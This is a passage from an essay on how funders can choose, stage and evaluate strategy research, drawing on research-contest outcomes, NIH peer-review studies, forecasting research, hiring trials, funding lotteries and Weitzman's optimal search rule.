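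Even a modest return like that could justify the contest's cost. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) points out that a charity distributing tens of millions of dollars should be glad to pay for an improvement of a fraction of a percent. If the amount is $50 million, an improvement of about a quarter of a percent covers the $119,500 that GiveWell paid out. The true cost was higher, because most entrants worked for far less than a normal wage. If each entry took a week, the 49 entries used about a researcher-year, worth another $150,000 on the earlier figure, and an improvement of about half a percent would cover the total.

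In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest on a much broader subject, asking for new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions and that six winners shared $225,000.

| | GiveWell, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
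|---|---|---|
| Entries | 49 | 135 |
| Contest prizes | $99,500 | $225,000 |
| Separate award for earlier work | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| Effect the funder expected or reported | One programme's estimate changes by 5 to 10%; a new way of showing uncertainty | Judges' views didn't move much |

The announcement doesn't describe how the entries affected any estimate or grant. When a reader asked, a staff member replied that the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' views much overall. The judges had wanted the best challenges to their own position, so unsurprisingly the winners were less worried about AI than the judges were. One reader was upset because the list of winners made it look as though Open Philanthropy had stopped treating AI as urgent.

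The separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The superforecasters were less worried than the experts, but they underestimated progress in AI even more than the experts did. A funder who pays for the best challenge to its view may therefore get a well-argued but mistaken one, which can still be worth having if it makes the funder check its reasons.

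GiveWell got more measurable results from its contest than Open Philanthropy did, mainly because it asked a narrower question. Entrants had to propose a change to a published model that could materially alter its result, so GiveWell could make the change and check the effect. Open Philanthropy's judges had no shared model of AI risk, and a good argument could change one judge's view but not another's. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty on a larger scale with its *Cause Exploration Prizes*, which invited people to suggest new areas to fund and drew over 150 entries. Such suggestions can take years to lead to a grant.

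### What happened when mayors heard the evidence

Both funders had asked for criticism, so they were unusually ready to use it. The best evidence on people who haven't asked comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could pay to learn what a study had found about programmes for young children. They paid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, giving up about $36 worth on average. They would pay more for a large study than a small one, but didn't care whether it came from a rich or a poorer country. Officials who saw the result moved their beliefs towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. On average, they showed no sign of accepting only results they already agreed with.

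The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on research. At a convention, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

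This is encouraging, because the effect lasted and the mayors had other things to do at the convention, but the effect is small in absolute terms. If 38% of 881 mayors attended and the session led one in ten of those to change policy, it changed policy in about 33 municipalities. The evidence may also have mattered less than it seems. Some mayors may have just learned that reminder letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any studies might have worked as well.

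Strategy researchers usually ask for changes that are much harder to make than sending reminder letters. The letters are cheap, easy and good for the city's budget, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. A foundation that learns its main programme does harm has to disappoint its staff and the groups it supports if it acts on the finding. The study in the earlier example was worth up to 375,000 dollars if the funder had a 50% chance of acting on the answer. At a 10% chance, it would be worth at most 75,000 dollars, which wouldn't pay one researcher for a year.

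### Who gets the credit?

The study of mayors had a control group, but no comparable evidence shows what would have happened without Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute says it was "involved in the germination of" existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance, among others. This is true, but "involved in" could mean anything from inventing an idea to hosting a seminar about it. Sandberg is more careful and says that many people outside the institute did most of the work of building these fields.

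Even sympathetic accounts credit different people. 80,000 Hours says William MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to emphasise the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems. Ough traces the same school of thought to Derek Parfit, John Broome and Bostrom, whose astronomical waste argument appeared in 2003.

Even complete records would not show how to divide the credit for a field's success. Suppose a new field needs someone to write a book explaining the problem, a donor, and someone to run the first organisation. Together the three do 90 units of good, but without any one of them they would do none. Each can truthfully say that all 90 units depended on them, but a funder who added up their claims would count 270 units, three times the real total. A funder can also give too little credit. If two people were about to write the same book, neither made a difference alone,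 because the other would have written it, even though the field needed one of them to.

Long delays make it even harder. A donor who reviewed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, after its first three years, would have found many papers on human enhancement and no sign of a bestseller on AI. Sandberg concludes that funders should give long-term support with few conditions. He may be right, but a group that will never produce anything can ask for the same support, and after three years funders may not be able to tell it apart from a group that will.

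The success rate of strategy research is unknown, because advocates list the successes and nobody has counted the attempts. If three big successes came from 30 serious attempts, a new project has perhaps a 10% chance of succeeding on that scale. If they came from 3,000, it has a 0.1% chance. Sandberg's report helps a little, since it describes many topics for which he reports no effect on any decision, from drugs that might strengthen love to whether civilisations age. But his institute lasted nineteen years, and groups that run out of money after two rarely publish a final report.

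Counting how often people act on research could also reward the wrong work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent worldwide famine. Several governments then acted on population: President Nixon set up a commission, many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. Ehrlich's influence on these policies is as uncertain as Bostrom's influence on AI governance. But if we judged strategy research only by whether governments acted on it, *The Population Bomb* would rank above everything that came out of Oxford, even though its forecast was wrong.

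## How well can successful projects and researchers be picked in advance?

A low success rate would matter less if funders could tell beforehand which strategy projects would succeed. Nobody has measured how well people can predict this for strategy research. But governments have paid scientists to judge grant applications for decades, and economists and psychologists have tested how well people predict the results of studies, so we can start with that evidence.

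### Two readings of the same grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks committees of scientists to score applications. It then funds them mostly in order of score until the money runs out. The scores are percentiles, so a score of 5 puts an application in roughly the best 5%.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the research that followed. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The comparison controlled for each applicant's earlier papers, grants and university, so the reviewers seem to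 have noticed something in the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, picking the one with the better score would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

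Both teams looked only at funded grants, with good reason. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would mix up the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. But leaving out rejected applicants makes reviewers look less perceptive than they are, and Fang and colleagues increased this bias by narrowing the range of grants further.

Suppose that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results across all applications, and that both follow bell curves. Among the 10% of applications with the best scores, the correlation is only about 0.23. It is lower because the reviewers have already used most of what they know to reject the other 90%, not because they have become less perceptive. By the same calculation in reverse, the correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found among the top 20% would correspond to about 0.19 across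 all applications. That is a rough guess, because citations don't follow a bell curve and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Exceptions to the funding rules also distort the evidence. NIH staff sometimes fund an application with a poor score because they have another reason to think it is promising. A sample of funded grants therefore includes these applications but leaves out ordinary ones with similar scores. In Li and Agha's data, the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested.

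The two papers also address different questions. In the narrower sample, each extra percentile point went with about ten fewer citations, so a ten-point difference would amount to a large share of a typical grant's citations. An average difference like that matters to an agency with thousands of grants, although part of it may come from the dates of the grants, because newer grants tend to have better scores and scientists now cite one another more. But citations vary so much among grants with the same score that the difference is almost useless for choosing between two good applications.

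Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise the top 2% of applications and the clearly weak ones, but can't rank those in between, where the NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff. They also offer an explanation for the top 2% that gives reviewers less credit, the Matthew effect, in which success attracts more success. In one funding competition, applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much money as those who narrowly lost.

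### How many reviewers would it take?

Predictions are weak partly because reviewers of the same application often disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers who habitually disagreed with their colleagues accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing them would do little to reduce it. Differences between applications accounted for about 24%, and 55% was unexplained by the model. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

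Adding reviewers helps because their errors partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, then the reliability of the average of n reviewers is:

reliability of n reviewers = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the reliability of a single reviewer (r) was between 0.17 and 0.37. If r is 0.25, three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.5, and it takes nine to reach 0.75, the usual standard for "good" reliability. A funder of strategy research would struggle to find nine, because the field has perhaps a few dozen full-time researchers and many of the suitable ones will know the applicant.

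Nine reviewers can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all learned the subject from the same few books. Their reliability, meaning how closely they agree, sets only an upper limit on their accuracy.

A cheaper improvement is to ask reviewers for separate ratings on several criteria instead of one overall score. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes found in the 1990s that this made reviewers more consistent. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, Arkes and Dawes took the result to NIH officials, whose reaction "was intensely negative". A strategy funder could ask separately whether the question is clear, whether the researcher has a way to approach it, and who would act on the answer.

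### Forecasting what a study will find

Judging a proposal partly means predicting its results, which people can do moderately well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and others to forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank and field did not correlate with accuracy. As a group, the experts came closer to the actual figures than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 incentives, and ranking is mainly what a funder needs to do when choosing between projects.

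That was a single experiment. Much broader evidence now comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers have collected forecasts of their results from more than 4,700 people. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined its first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field didn't increase accuracy, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. Some people did consistently well across studies.

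Forecasters do worse at predicting societal trends than at predicting the results of experiments. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts for a year, after seeing past data on each trend. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or a sample of the general public. Expertise in the subject did help here, as did using simple models and working with people from other disciplines.

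Many studies have also tried to predict which published findings will hold up when repeated. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences held up. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, people predicted this either by trading on a market whose prices served as forecasts or by discussing each claim in a group before judging it. The market classified 73% of the findings correctly and the groups 68%. Given one finding that held up and one that didn't, each method gave the higher forecast to the one that held up about 76% of the time. These accuracy figures rest on only 37 repeated studies, so the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

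Experience doesn't seem to matter much here either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and experienced judges didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Computer programs have been less dependable than people. In the last round of a competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, only 8 of 15 teams scored better than they would have by always forecasting 50%.

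The gap between 54% and 76% is larger than it sounds. Suppose a funder can pay for twenty of 100 proposed strategy projects, and ten of the 100 would succeed. The table shows how many successes the funder can expect, assuming the scores of the good and bad proposals follow bell curves of the same width.

| How the funder chooses | Expected successes in 20 grants |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.0 |
| Scores that favour the better proposal 54% of the time | 2.4 |
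| Scores that favour the better proposal 76% of the time | 5.1 |
| Perfect foresight | 10 |

Strategy funders shouldn't expect to reach 76%. People who predict whether a finding will hold up can read the finished paper, see how large the study was and notice a suspiciously weak result, whereas a grant reviewer has only a plan. This is a reason to pay for some good written work after it is finished, through prizes or awards. But Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that researchers then have to fund the work themselves and accept the loss if they don't win, which gives an advantage to people with money behind them.

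Even successful forecasts are a poor substitute for checking. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that repeating a study is much more informative than predicting the result of a replication.

### What a strategy funder can borrow

The accuracy figures don't carry over to strategy research, because they all depend on a result that arrives fairly soon and that everyone accepts. An experiment has a measured effect, and an NIH grant has citations, though they are an imperfect measure. When a strategy paper argues that a foundation should care less about one risk and more about another, people may still be arguing about it in twenty years. The tournaments on societal change are probably the closest comparison, but they had answers within a year.

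Some of the methods should still work. Averaging several independent judgments cancels errors on any subject, provided the reviewers write down their views before they talk to each other. A funder should also give little weight to a reviewer's confidence or seniority, and should mark down optimistic forecasts. If reviewers say that projects have a 40% chance of changing somebody's grants, and past projects with that forecast did so 20% of the time, the funder should use 20%.

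To learn which reviewers to listen to, a funder needs to compare their past forecasts with what happened. It can't check whether a project improved the long-run future, but it can ask reviewers beforehand whether the researcher will finish, whether outside readers will find the question clearer afterwards, and whether a named decision-maker will do anything differently within two years. After fifty projects, it would have some idea whose forecasts to trust. The danger is that the funder starts choosing projects that score well on these questions and forgets that they cover only part of what it wanted.

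### Can anyone spot a strategy researcher?

A funder could also judge people instead of projects. Carrick Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He thought that skill at disentanglement research, which separates a vague area into clear questions, was rare, and wrote that it "does not necessarily correlate strongly with other talents or expertise". He compared it to an aptitude for mathematics or languages. As far as he could tell, the only good sign that someone had this skill was that they had already done such research well.

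Flynn based this impression on his own failed attempts and on watching people he considered much more capable struggle too. It may well be right about the people he met, but almost everyone who comes close to getting a job at an Oxford research institute is clever and well educated. Among such people, cleverness could look unrelated to success at disentanglement even if it matters a great deal in the wider population, for the same reason that NIH scores look uninformative among the best applications.

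One commenter on the post suggested that people might instead be failing because the circumstances were bad for creative thinking. They felt that the fate of the world depended on the answer, that every day counted, and that famous thinkers had already tried. If so, some of the people Flynn's test would reject could do good work somewhere more relaxed.

Suppose one researcher in ten is talented and succeeds in half of all attempts, while everyone else succeeds in 5%. One success raises the chance that a researcher is talented from 10% to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. Past success is therefore a very good guide in this example, but a researcher with only one success is nearly as likely to have been lucky as talented.

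Flynn also thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once it was finished. This can be true even if, as Rozendal and colleagues warn, the value of a strategy project is hard to assess even afterwards. An experienced reader can see that a muddled question has become clear without knowing whether anyone will make a better decision because of it. A track record of clear work is worth having, and recruiters can check for it even when they can't tell whether the work improved any decisions.

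Research on scientific careers gives Flynn some support. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers they publish. Scientists often have their biggest success fairly early, but mainly because they publish more papers then. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, the impact of a paper is a product of two numbers:

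impact = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the particular paper, and Q is the scientist's ability to turn an idea into a highly cited paper. They found that Q changes little over a career. A scientist's past papers are therefore evidence of their Q, but all of them together are a much better guide than the most famous one, which probably had an unusually high p.

The timing result is a reason for caution about hiring someone because of a recent success. If the order of a researcher's papers is random, the best of 20 has a one-in-four chance of being among the last five, however the first fifteen rank against each other. So there is no reason to write off a good researcher after ten years without a hit, or to expect one hit to be followed by another. These findings are hard to apply to strategy research because they measure success by citations, and some of the most useful strategy work may be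 a private memo to one grantmaker. Many strategy researchers also publish too little for anyone to estimate their Q.

Choosing people instead of projects can also be unfair. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a comparison at Canada's health research agency. When reviewers focused on the scientist, the agency funded 13.9% of applications from men and 9.2% of those from women. When they focused on the proposed science, the two rates did not differ significantly. If every funder followed Flynn's advice and backed only people who had already succeeded, newcomers could enter the field only by working unpaid.

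### Trial projects and short contracts

The obvious remedy is to let newcomers try the work. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are curious about macrostrategy pick a research question and spend 10 or 20 hours on it to find out whether they like the work. It doesn't expect great insights from this, but an employer could use similar trials to choose researchers. If a researcher-year of 2,000 hours costs $150,000, a paid 20-hour trial costs $1,500, so 100 trials would cost as much as one year-long appointment.

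Psychologists call a test like this a work sample, because the candidate does part of the actual job. In an influential 1998 review of hiring methods, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that work samples had a correlation of 0.54 with later job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.33, slightly above intelligence tests and below structured interviews. Employers see only how the people they hire perform, which can make hiring methods look worse than they are, and the same problem affects grant reviewers. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often corrected for this too generously, making hiring methods look too good.

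A correlation of 0.33 is still useful. If an employer hires the top scorer out of ten candidates on such a test, the new employee will on average perform about half a standard deviation better than a typical candidate. With a perfect test, the difference would be about one and a half standard deviations. But these studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and most of the jobs have little in common with strategy research.

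Twenty hours is enough to see whether someone can take a vague question, split it into parts and admit what they don't know, but not how they cope with a year of abstract work without clear feedback, which 80,000 Hours considers part of the job. Written samples are also becoming less informative. Kamerlin (2026), in *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, argues that AI-written applications, rising numbers of applicants and inflated scores have in effect turned many European funding schemes into lotteries. An employer would probably learn more by spending an hour raising objections to the candidate's work and seeing how they respond.

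A short contract is a longer and more expensive trial. The Future of Humanity Institute estimated that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. This figure doesn't show that the institute chose badly 70% of the time, or that even experts in the field can't recognise talent.

If an institute hires ten people, two of them excellent, and after a year judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will keep on average 1.6 of the excellent people and 1.6 of the others. It therefore extends 32% of contracts, and half of those who stay are excellent. An institute that extends three out of ten contracts at random has almost the same extension rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how well an institute judges people.

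The figure also doesn't show how well the institute chose its original hires. If only 5% of applicants were good enough to deserve an extension, then an institute that extends 30% of its contracts for good reasons chose six times better than chance, but if 30% were good enough, it did no better than chance. To tell the difference, we would have to know what happened to the applicants it turned down. Some departures had nothing to do with ability, since grants run out, universities freeze hiring, and people get better jobs. The institute was also glad when its researchers started new groups elsewhere, so some who left were among its successes.

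Short contracts have drawbacks that these numbers don't include. Someone with a year to prove themselves will avoid a question that needs three, and will spend the last few months looking for another job. Candidates with a permanent offer elsewhere may not apply. Germany's Max Planck Institutes instead give their directors money every year without asking for proposals, so that the directors can plan far ahead and take risks. Gigerenzer and colleagues think this has worked well for more than a century, but it depends on choosing the right directors, and 82% of them were men in 2021. A cautious strategy group could combine the two approaches by offering a paid trial, then a one-year contract, and then a long and fairly unconditional contract for the few people who do well.

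### Betting on a few large successes

Rozendal and colleagues recommend responding to poor prediction with hits-based giving, in which funders accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Open Philanthropy did much to popularise the approach among effective altruists.

Funding projects that will probably fail can be worthwhile if the successes are large enough, but a funder needs to support many projects to be likely to get one. If each project has a 5% chance of a big success, a funder needs 45 of them for a 90% chance of at least one. At $150,000 each, that is about $6.8 million. If the chance is 1%, it needs 230 projects and $34.5 million. A smaller donor's grants can still be worth the money in expectation, but they will most likely produce no big success.

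Such a funder will also learn very slowly. Suppose it has paid for 20 projects and none was a big success. This would happen 36% of the time if each project's chance of big success were 5%, and 82% of the time if it were 1%. The result is only about twice as likely at the lower chance, so the funder can always say that the hit is still to come, and people whose salaries depend on the next grant have an incentive to accept that.

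Li and Agha found that NIH reviewers' scores predicted very rare successes better than average ones. A score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, a larger drop than for citations in general. So reviewers don't seem to favour safe ideas over brilliant ones, at least among funded proposals.

A more basic objection, from the LessWrong discussion, is that such bets make sense only if they do good on average. Suppose each project costs one unit and has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of good. The average gain is four units after costs, and a patient funder should back as many projects as possible. Now add a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The average becomes a loss of one unit, so a funder who backs a hundred such projects should expect a net loss of 100 units, even if some of the projects succeed.

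The harm from a bad strategy project isn't limited to the money spent on it. This makes funding strategy research different from venture capital, to which defenders of hits-based giving often compare their approach. An investor in a failed start-up loses only the investment, so a wider spread of outcomes is usually good for the investor. A bad strategy project could send other people's money to the wrong risk or give someone a dangerous idea, and most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to take that chance.

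This doesn't rule out hits-based giving, because most strategy projects probably just produce a report that few people read. But funders have to estimate the chance and size of the harm as well as of the success, and they may need different people to estimate the harm. An enthusiast who can see why a strange project might be brilliant is unlikely to be the best person to imagine how it could go wrong. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since a harmful project considered by ten funders gets funded if just one of them misjudges it.

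### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good applications, the funder could stop asking them to. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers only identify the best 20%, from which the NIH could then choose at random. People call these schemes partial lotteries because no major funder proposes to draw lots among all applicants.

New Zealand's Health Research Council started a funding lottery in 2013 for early work that might transform a field. Panel members read six-page anonymous applications and decide only whether each idea is workable and potentially transformative. The council then ranks the applications that pass at random and funds them in that order until the money runs out. Gigerenzer and colleagues prefer a version that the Volkswagen Foundation has piloted, in which a few applications that all the reviewers consider outstanding are funded without entering the draw.

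Lotteries would save money if they made applying cheaper. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a survey of people involved with two funders, that applying and reviewing costs 13% of the value of the grants. Applicants bear 89% of that cost. In the example with 100 proposals, that 13% would pay for 2.6 more grants, which would produce 0.26 extra successes if the funder chose them at random. Reviewers who were right 54% of the time added about 0.4 successes, so the whole process would barely be worth its cost, but it would be worth many times its cost if reviewers were right 76% of the time.

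Lotteries haven't produced that saving so far. In pilot studies, applicants spent just as long on their proposals when they knew there would be a draw. The funder could fix this by accepting only two-page proposals, but the benefit would go mostly to the applicants.

Many researchers also dislike allocating grants by lottery. In a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for exploratory grants like the scheme's, but only 40% thought so for other kinds of grant. Support was highest among applicants who had won funding.

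When strategy research is funded by lottery, screening proposals before the draw matters most. Each proposal that passes has the same chance, so the average result is the average of the pool. If the pool contains projects that do serious harm, the draw will sometimes pick one. Reviewers would need to remove those first, along with questions nobody knows how to approach. If eight proposals were then left and there was money for four, a draw could reasonably save several days of argument over differences that the reviewers probably can't see.

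A draw would also give the funder a fair comparison between people who got a grant and equally promising people who didn't, which strategy research has never had. Forty applicants would be far too few to compare rates of big successes, since a 5% chance per person would produce about one in each group of twenty. But they might be enough to show whether the grants made people more likely to finish their project or stay in the field.

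## When should a project start small, continue or stop?

Funders who can't predict which strategy projects will succeed can pay for a small first investigation, or pilot, and then decide whether to fund the rest. That way, they can avoid paying in full for projects that fail.

### What a pilot buys

Suppose a project costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of being tractable. If it is, it will produce an answer worth $500,000, and if it isn't, it will produce nothing. A funder who pays for the whole project at once can expect to lose $50,000:

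0.3 × 500,000 − 200,000 = −50,000

Now suppose a $20,000 pilot would show for certain whether the question is tractable. The funder pays for the main project only if it is, and then gains $300,000:

0.3 × 300,000 − 20,000 = 70,000

The pilot makes the project worth funding because the funder no longer risks $200,000 on a hopeless question. If the pilot also does work that the main project would need anyway, the expected gain rises to $76,000.

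With these costs, a perfect pilot is worth running if the chance of tractability is between about 7% and 90%. Below 7%, the chance that the project will go ahead is too small to justify paying for the pilot. Above 90%, the funder does better to start the project without a pilot and accept the small risk of wasting the money.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong, and the gain shrinks quickly as errors become more common. The table assumes that the pilot is equally accurate on tractable and hopeless questions.

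| How often the pilot is right | Expected result for the funder |
|---|---|
| 100% | gain of $70,000 |
| 90% | gain of $47,000 |
| 80% | gain of $24,000 |
| 70% | gain of $1,000 |
| 60% | loss of $20,000 |

At 60%, even a favourable pilot result raises the chance of tractability only to 39%. The project needs a 40% chance to break even, so the funder would drop it whatever the result and lose the money spent on the pilot.

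Biased pilots are a bigger worry. The person who runs the pilot often hopes to run the main project too, and so has a reason to report that the project looks promising. If they approve every tractable question but also half of the hopeless ones, the expected gain is zero. A funder could reduce the bias by paying someone else to judge the pilot, or by promising the researcher other work if the main project is rejected.

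A pilot is also more useful if it looks for a specific obstacle than if it just starts work on the question. The funder learns very little from a month of work without an answer if the question could take anywhere from one researcher-year to thousands. Before a long comparison of campaigns against factory farming, for instance, a researcher could ask the campaign groups whether they will share their records. If they refuse, the funder finds out after a few phone calls.

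### Which question should go first?

A funder with several promising questions also has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for cases where the searcher will use only the best result. Suppose a foundation has room for one new programme and could investigate two candidates:

| | Question one | Question two |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigating | $50,000 | $20,000 |
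| Chance of a useful answer | 20% | 60% |
| Value of that answer | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected net gain | $150,000 | $160,000 |
| Reservation value | $750,000 | about $267,000 |

Question two is cheaper, more likely to succeed and has a higher expected net gain, yet the foundation should start with question one.

The reason is in the last row. A question's reservation value is the sure payoff that would make the foundation indifferent between taking that payoff and paying to investigate. For a question that either succeeds or yields nothing, it is:

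reservation value = value of the answer − cost / chance of success

Weitzman's rule is to investigate the question with the highest reservation value first and stop once the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining question.

A foundation that starts with question one can skip question two if it gets the million-dollar answer, and can still investigate question two if it doesn't. Its expected gain is $278,000. A foundation that starts with question two will go on to question one whatever it finds, because even a $300,000 answer is worth less than $750,000. It therefore always pays for both investigations, and its expected gain is $274,000. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar explanation of Weitzman's own example, in which the searcher learns more about what to do next by starting with the option that looks worse.

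The order matters little, since the two orders differ by only $4,000. Stopping at the wrong time costs much more. If the foundation starts with question two and stops after getting its $300,000 answer, its expected gain falls to $220,000.

Weitzman concluded that long shots with large payoffs are often good places to begin. This supports looking for crucial considerations early in strategy research. It doesn't require a precise estimate of the odds, since question one should still go first if its chance of success is only 7%. But if the foundation can afford only one investigation, it should choose question two, which has the higher expected net gain. So a small donor and a large one could reasonably start with different questions from the same list.

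The formula is simpler when researchers have several ways to find the same answer. They should start with the method that has the highest chance of success per dollar. For example, a $2,000 interview with a 10% chance of settling the question should come before a $15,000 literature review with a 30% chance.

The rule applies only when the questions are independent, so that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others, and the searcher can't investigate two at once or abandon one halfway. That last condition excludes pilots. Weitzman admitted that many of the assumptions were unrealistic, but thought that something like the rule should remain part of any good search.

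Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values still give the best order for many kinds of searcher who learn as they go. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) found that both the order and the stopping point can change if the searcher may take an option without investigating it. Suppose question one has failed, and the foundation could adopt the second programme without studying it. If a useless programme does no harm, adopting it without a study is worth $180,000 on average, while studying it first is worth $160,000, because the study would only confirm a choice that the foundation should make anyway.

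### Staged investigations at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has chosen causes through a sequence of pilots since it was a project called GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, planned to spend about 20 hours on each "shallow" investigation and about three months on each deeper one. For every cause, investigators asked what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. Some shallow investigations took much longer than 20 hours, especially the one on climate change, which has an enormous literature.

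The first stage has grown since then. According to Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *Lead Researcher* (2022), a shallow investigation of a cause in global health and wellbeing lasted about three weeks and included conversations with three to five experts. A medium investigation could take a few months and involve 10 to 20 experts. The next step was a search for someone to run the programme. At each step, the team decided whether the cause was promising enough to continue.

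According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a cause moves past the shallow stage of investigation only if it looks promising on importance, neglectedness and tractability. In the medium stage, the investigator reviews the literature, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes a few exploratory grants to find out whether the area has enough opportunities that meet the funder's standard for cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving may still stay out of an area that passes this stage if it can't find the right leader.

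Funders seem to drop most of the causes they investigate. Coefficient Giving has investigated hundreds since 2012. Open Philanthropy lists five new areas that it entered from 2021 to 2023 based on its global health and wellbeing team's research, including South Asian air quality and global public health policy. These counts cover different periods and parts of the organisation, so they can't be used to calculate the share of investigated causes that it entered. GiveWell's early list of shallow investigations includes AI, biosecurity and the treatment of farm animals, which all became large programmes, as well as geomagnetic storms and near-Earth asteroids, which didn't.

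Suppose a team studies 100 causes for three weeks each, then the best 20 for another three months each. At $150,000 per researcher-year, this costs about $1.65 million, compared with $3.75 million for spending three months on every cause. The saving is worthwhile only if three weeks is enough to recognise the good causes. For a team that helps to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, wrongly dropping one excellent cause could easily cost more than the $2.1 million saved.

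Early assessments of tractability may be unreliable. Karnofsky reported that GiveWell's assessments of opportunities in unfamiliar fields changed rapidly with new information. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, wrote that tractability is typically the hardest criterion to assess in a new cause, and that many causes fall into a vague middle range. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it used to, because a cause that looks intractable in its second year may look tractable in its fifth. It cites the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, which it supported early and which later won major legal changes in New York and California.

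An experienced funder finds that a short investigation is better at showing how large and how neglected a problem is than how tractable it is. The funder is judging whether money can make progress on a cause, which differs from whether researchers can answer a question, but the two are similar enough for the finding to be discouraging. The pilot in the $200,000 example was meant solely to reveal tractability.

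Small grants are another kind of pilot. Coefficient Giving's *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, written in the GiveWell Labs days, proposed spending around $100,000 on each of several projects, partly to learn about their fields. The team reserved the right to stop following any project if it wasn't learning enough to justify the time. This rule is sensible, but it only covers the funder's attention, and the grantee may carry on for years.

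### When is a long report finished?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, planned a fairly simple evaluation of what the organisation's technical advisers had said about when transformative AI would arrive. The question was urgent because Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide a growing budget. Complications kept coming up, and the evaluation turned into a much longer project.

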